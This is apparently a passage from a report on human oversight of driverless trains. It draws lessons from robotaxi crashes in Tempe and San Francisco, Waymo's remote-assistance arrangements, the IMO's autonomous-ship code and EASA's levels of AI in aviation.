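After a miss, the operator has only the video to go on. Suppose a person on the track becomes visible 240 metres ahead, the median distance at which drivers in German field trials noticed someone by day. This is generous for a remote operator, because in an informal Dutch comparison the driver on board recognised signals earlier than the remote driver did. With braking at 1.1 metres per second squared, the operator has this long to notice the person, decide and get the brakes to act:

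| Speed | Time available |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 41 seconds |
| 40 km/h | 17 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 7 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 0.7 seconds |

An operator watching a single train in a yard could well prevent the collision, but nobody could do so at 80 km/h, even with a perfect picture.

An operator watching 20 trains is unlikely to spot a person in time, even at 40 km/h. If the operator looks at each train for three seconds in turn, each one comes up once a minute, so the chance of looking at the right screen within the 17 seconds available is about 28 per cent. If false stops take up half of the operator's time, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The operator must also recognise the person in a three-second glance, without an alert. Designers of a driverless service therefore shouldn't count on the operator as a second detector, even if a future rule based on Article 14 of the AI Act requires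 a stop button.

An operator can still prevent some collisions by acting on information from elsewhere. If a signaller reports a trespasser, or one train detects someone the next might miss, the operator can stop or slow every train on that stretch. To do this, the operator needs a good link to the signallers. The Europe's Rail human-factors report found in a Dutch simulation that automatic trains increased traffic controllers' workload because the trains' information didn't match the controllers' systems and procedures.

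The operator may not learn of a collision. A driver in the cab would hear or feel an impact, but the Dutch remote drivers could hear the train only through an open video call with the crew. A train with nobody on board would need microphones or impact sensors to register that it had hit someone it failed to detect, so that the person could get help before the next train arrived.

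## Human oversight of driverless cars, ships and aircraft

Robotaxis already carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so they provide experience of driverless service that trains on open lines still lack. Driverless ships and aircraft have been used far less in service, but their regulators have described in more detail what the people in charge must be able to do. In each case, a developer needs to know how well the detector must perform, who will check the evidence and who can step in if the detector fails.

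### The "careful and competent" driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human driver as the benchmark for self-driving cars, as Tagiew and Balaji propose for trains. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles that aims to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without such cars.

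The Act's careful-driver standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text message. British courts are familiar with this standard, since the law on careless driving uses almost the same words. But a court applies it to one driver on one occasion, and a developer needs a numerical limit. Even a careful driver overlooks some pedestrians in dark clothes, and the Act does not state how many a car may overlook.

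Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A developer therefore can't pass the test by having someone keep watch from behind the wheel or on a video screen. A person in the car may still be its "user-in-charge", who must take over after a proper warning but isn't responsible for how the car drives before then. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator.

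The Act became law in May 2024, but authorising cars under it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and that in spring 2026 companies could begin small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver. On that timetable, no car can yet have gone through the full procedure.

### From missed stop signs to test images

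ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles, covers how to turn a general safety target into a detector that engineers can test. Developers follow a cycle of requirements, design, data and testing. At each stage they must justify their choices and report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which may be able to compensate for them.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins is one of the York researchers behind AMLAS, and the example is the same stop-sign detector, with the same requirement to find a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images. The BSI version explains where such a figure comes from:

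1. A safety analysis of the whole car sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs the car should meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
3. They work out how close the car may come before it must react, from its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.
4. The system's designer decides how many images with a detection the car needs before it responds. The requirement for each image follows from that.

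Hawkins does not say how many misses are permissible. The requirement for each image has the same weakness as recall on railway images, because a detector can meet it by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every image while never finding the twentieth in any. If a car with this detector passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles, it misses ten of them.

The example describes the compromises in its data more openly than most. The car is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developer removes signs that Britain doesn't use, and accepts a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developer uses a generative AI model to make more, and people check a random sample of them. The independent final test includes combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low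 light.

One requirement again uses human performance as the standard. The detector must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The evidence is the same simulated-fog test as in the AMLAS example, but no human drivers were tested on the same images, so the test can't support the comparison. Railway researchers are better placed to make such a comparison, because they could repeat the ATO-Sense simulator experiments with fog.

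Hawkins's example concerns signs, which stay in place. Hawkins notes that a car could use its GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is, which no system can do for a pedestrian. The example's distance of 80 metres also suits a car better than a train. A car braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 79 km/h, while a train braking firmly at 1 metre per second squared can do so only from about 46 km/h.

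### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. UL, a safety-testing organisation, first published it in 2020. It lists many hazards and topics, from pedestrians in unusual clothing to faults in maintenance, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different miss rates.

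Its most useful idea for railways is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. For example, the Bremen calculation depends on the claim that two detection channels rarely miss the same person. An operator whose safety case makes this claim has to keep looking for cases in which both channels missed the same person.

### Tempe, 2018

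On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

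The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The software calculated that she would be in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

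Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, so they had added a one-second delay while the system checked the danger before braking. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm for the safety driver and slowed gently. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

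The car was travelling at about 69 km/h and hit her at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 25 km/h. Tagiew's argument that even late braking is useful clearly applies here.

The safety driver was looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber rarely checked the recordings it had of its drivers. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

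Uber's engineers in effect made the safety driver responsible for the cases their delay did not cover, while the company removed the second person who might have noticed her inattention. A railway could make the same mistake by raising a detector's threshold to reduce needless stops and relying on a remote operator to catch the extra hazards it would miss.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

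The most detailed account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, both hired by Cruise, although their findings were critical of the company. According to Exponent, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where the woman was. Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision because it clears the lane. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

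At first, Cruise's remote staff had little more information than the car did. The early video clips showed the impact but stopped before the dragging, and a longer recording arrived only in the small hours. By the time the company met regulators the next day, many employees knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not point it out. They relied on the video to show it, and the video didn't always play properly.

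California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, fined the company 1.5 million dollars because its crash reports had left out the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up the robotaxi business that December.

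A train that restarts automatically, as the Dutch test train can, could easily repeat this failure. AutomatedTrain's rule that a person must approve the restart is safer, but only if that person can see under and beside the train. Cruise's staff, for example, couldn't have made a good decision from the first clips.

### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the strongest safety figures for driverless cars. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

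Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons. Outsiders can check part of them, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports, but the mileage comes from the company and the human benchmark depends on many choices. The figures also can't show whether the cars reduce deaths, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only one or two over the whole distance. Even so, the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain a reduction in injuries this large, and no railway detector is supported by comparable evidence.

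A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car, because all the cars run the same software. The term for this in the EU's railway rules is "systematic failure". In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software had driven some of them into gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled more than 3,000 because they might drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo had updated the software.

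#### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote assistants usually advise a robotaxi rather than drive it. When the software is uncertain, the car sends images and a question to an assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. The car still steers and brakes itself. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

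With such numbers, nobody is watching most of the cars. The arrangement can help in situations the software flags as uncertain but, as on trains, it cannot help when the detector has missed a pedestrian.

Remote workers' answers can also be wrong. The NTSB is investigating the school-bus cases, including one in Austin in January 2026. According to its preliminary account, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software had reacted correctly at first, and the human check made the outcome worse. Finding the cause therefore required examining the worker's answer as well as the detector.

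A different weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but in many cases they first requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still in junctions that were already congested. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This approach reduces the number of requests rather than adding staff to answer them.

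In the United States, most of this learning happens after cars have entered service. No federal authority approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, some states require permits, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. A railway detector has to pass an assessment before it enters service, which is slower but doesn't rely on public use to reveal the first faults.

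### A voluntary code for ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The code is voluntary for now, but the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

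The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" as its standard and gives no miss rate or detection distance. The applicant and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) agree on the criteria and tests for each ship. This resembles the railway's comparison with a reference system, except that the reference is an entire crewed ship and nobody has to list its functions one by one.

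Two details of the approval process would be worth copying. Remote operators must take part in realistic tests of the system before it is certified, so the people who will rely on it help to judge the evidence. The code also makes the number of ships per control centre part of the approval, so if a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the flag state may have to review the assumptions again. For a railway, going from four trains per operator to twenty would be a much larger change.

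#### Keeping a lookout with cameras

The MASS Code has no separate rule on lookout. Ships must follow the existing collision regulations (COLREG), and their navigation systems must maintain "adequate situational awareness". Rule 5 of COLREG, which dates from 1972, requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Margat and Stadermann (2024), in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, report that legal scholars generally accept cameras and microphones for this purpose but disagree about whether the rule needs new wording first.

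Classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships on behalf of governments, have been more specific. According to Margat and Stadermann, the Norwegian society DNV wants remote operators to be able to detect things on video as well as a crew could from the bridge. The French society Bureau Veritas expects sensors to detect a life raft or a person in the water up to several hundred metres away.

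All-round video from a ship is hard to send ashore. Margat and Stadermann estimate that a view sharp enough to recognise objects 5 kilometres away would need over 100 megapixels at 30 images a second, or about 72 gigabits a second in uncompressed colour. They conclude that even after compression to about 150 megabits a second, no satellite link or medium-range radio can carry it. DNV also doubts that continuous video is practical for a whole voyage, though it may work for docking.

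For most of a voyage, an operator ashore will probably depend on what the ship's software has detected. If the software misses a small fishing boat, the boat won't appear on the operator's screen, and the operator won't know there is a problem, even with plenty of time to respond.

A ship usually has time to respond when it detects something, especially another large ship, but it may have much less when it detects a person in the water. At 15 knots, a ship takes about 11 minutes to cover 5 kilometres. If its sensors first detect a person 300 metres ahead, it reaches them in 39 seconds. A large cargo ship may need more than a kilometre to stop, and although it can try to turn away, it responds slowly.

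#### A master who is somewhere else

Every ship under the code must have a human master, the officer with overall responsibility. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The crew and remote operators must be able to supervise and override the system and interpret its output. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

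In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) works from a draft of the Code and sees a contradiction between human oversight and the definition of an autonomous ship as one that needs no human intervention. The adopted text largely avoids this contradiction because it applies "autonomous" to processes that determine their own actions under specified conditions, and a person can supervise such a process without intervening in it.

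Under the code, crew and operators should "always" be able and prepared to take over without risk to the task, but few people could do that after eight quiet hours at a screen. The code also calls on companies to design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but it doesn't explain how. British law takes almost the opposite approach for cars, where a vehicle that needs somebody ready to intervene doesn't count as self-driving.

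In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a company makes somebody responsible for a ship without giving them the information, time or means to control it. He wants the trial period to include attempted overrides under time pressure, poor connections and alarms from several ships at once. He argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than voyages without accidents. The Dutch railway trials would not meet his standard because they left out deliberate failures.

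The code already addresses part of this problem by requiring the system to treat an abnormal situation as an alarm when it affects more than one ship, and to let an operator pass the alerts for selected ships to a colleague. It also requires a plan for rescuing people, with equipment that works even if no crew is on board, but there is no equivalent requirement yet for when a driverless train hits somebody.

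### Levels of AI in aviation

Aircraft have had autopilots for a century, but pilots remain in charge of them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore classified AI by the authority it leaves to people, while the railway grades describe which tasks the machine performs. EASA described four levels in a paper of September 2026 for the International Civil Aviation Organization:

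| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supplies information that doesn't bear on decisions | Decides and acts |
| 1 | Assists, for example by analysing data or suggesting options | Decides |
| 2 | Works in a team with the person and can take decisions automatically | Oversees the AI and can step in |
| 3 | Runs the operation through advanced automation | Is at a distance, or absent |

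EASA divides Level 2 by whether the person keeps full authority over what the AI does or shares some of it. The difference matters in an emergency because a pilot who has to approve a manoeuvre and a pilot who has to stop one need different information at different moments. The same applies to a remote operator who must authorise a train to restart and one who can only cancel a restart that has already begun.

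EASA's latest formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and covers AI only up to Level 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, among other subjects, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

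The legal background is almost the same as for rail, since both sectors are in the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed rules to each sector. EASA presents the specifications as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Rail has no comparable draft, so it could start from the aviation text. But a detector that decides by itself when a driverless train should brake, with nobody on board, is closer to Level 3 than to the assistance and teamwork that the draft covers.

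EASA has begun to examine Level 3 separately, in guidance that is not yet binding. The proposed third issue of its concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA writes that this draft deals with operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. According to EASA, the previous issue covered AI only up to systems that take decisions under human oversight.

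Neither document makes the safety target easier to meet. EASA expects its specifications to maintain the current level of safety, which for large aeroplanes means that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, the same figure as the stricter railway target. Developers of learned software for aircraft therefore face the same shortage of test evidence. In its September paper, EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and the accident in Tempe supports this.

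### What carries over to trains

| | Target | Who checks the evidence | Who can intervene | What the vehicle can do at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Britain: a careful and competent driver; US: no federal figure | Britain: the government, before use; US: mainly the manufacturer, with regulators stepping in later | Remote staff, mostly when the car asks | Brake hard or swerve |
| Ships | The safety of a conventional ship | The flag state | A master on board or ashore | Turn or slow down, often too late for a person in the water |
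| Aircraft | At least the current level of safety | EASA and national authorities | A pilot at Levels 1 and 2; at Level 3 perhaps nobody on board | Climb, descend or turn, but not stop |
| Trains | An acceptable risk, possibly judged against a driver | The assessment body, then the authority | A remote operator, mostly after the train has stopped | Sound the horn and brake |

The Tempe lesson about tracking applies to trains almost unchanged. A detector should keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and the train should react to anything solid in its profile, even if the software can't classify it. AutomatedTrain's rule of treating every object on the track alike does this at 40 km/h. The Cruise lesson also applies to trains, which should stay where they are after any possible impact until somebody has looked underneath. The full recording also has to reach the control centre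 quickly.

Railways could follow shipping by approving a control centre for a stated number of vehicles, together with a plan for alarms that affect several of them at once. The San Francisco power cut is a reason to test that plan with every train in the fleet needing help at the same time, because a trial with one train can't show whether requests would queue.

Other parts of this oversight transfer badly to railways. Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because its cars travel millions of miles among pedestrians every week. Trains meet people on the track so rarely that even a large fleet would need many years for a similar comparison, and by then the railway would already have taken the risk it wanted to measure. Equipment that broadcasts their position also helps ships and aircraft avoid many collisions. Trespassers carry no such equipment, so a railway detector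 has to locate them without a broadcast signal.

Oversight of fast trains can't rely on the operator having as much time to think as a ship's remote master, either. A fast train reaches a person about five seconds after the person is first seen, so an operator who was sent a question would barely finish reading it in that time.

Uber's one-second delay could be reasonable on a train, although in Tempe it used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained before impact. A train at 160 km/h that detects a fallen tree well over a kilometre ahead can spend a second confirming the detection before it makes an emergency stop, because it travels only 44 metres in that time. It should still sound its horn immediately, since a second's earlier warning may be enough for somebody standing on the track to get clear.
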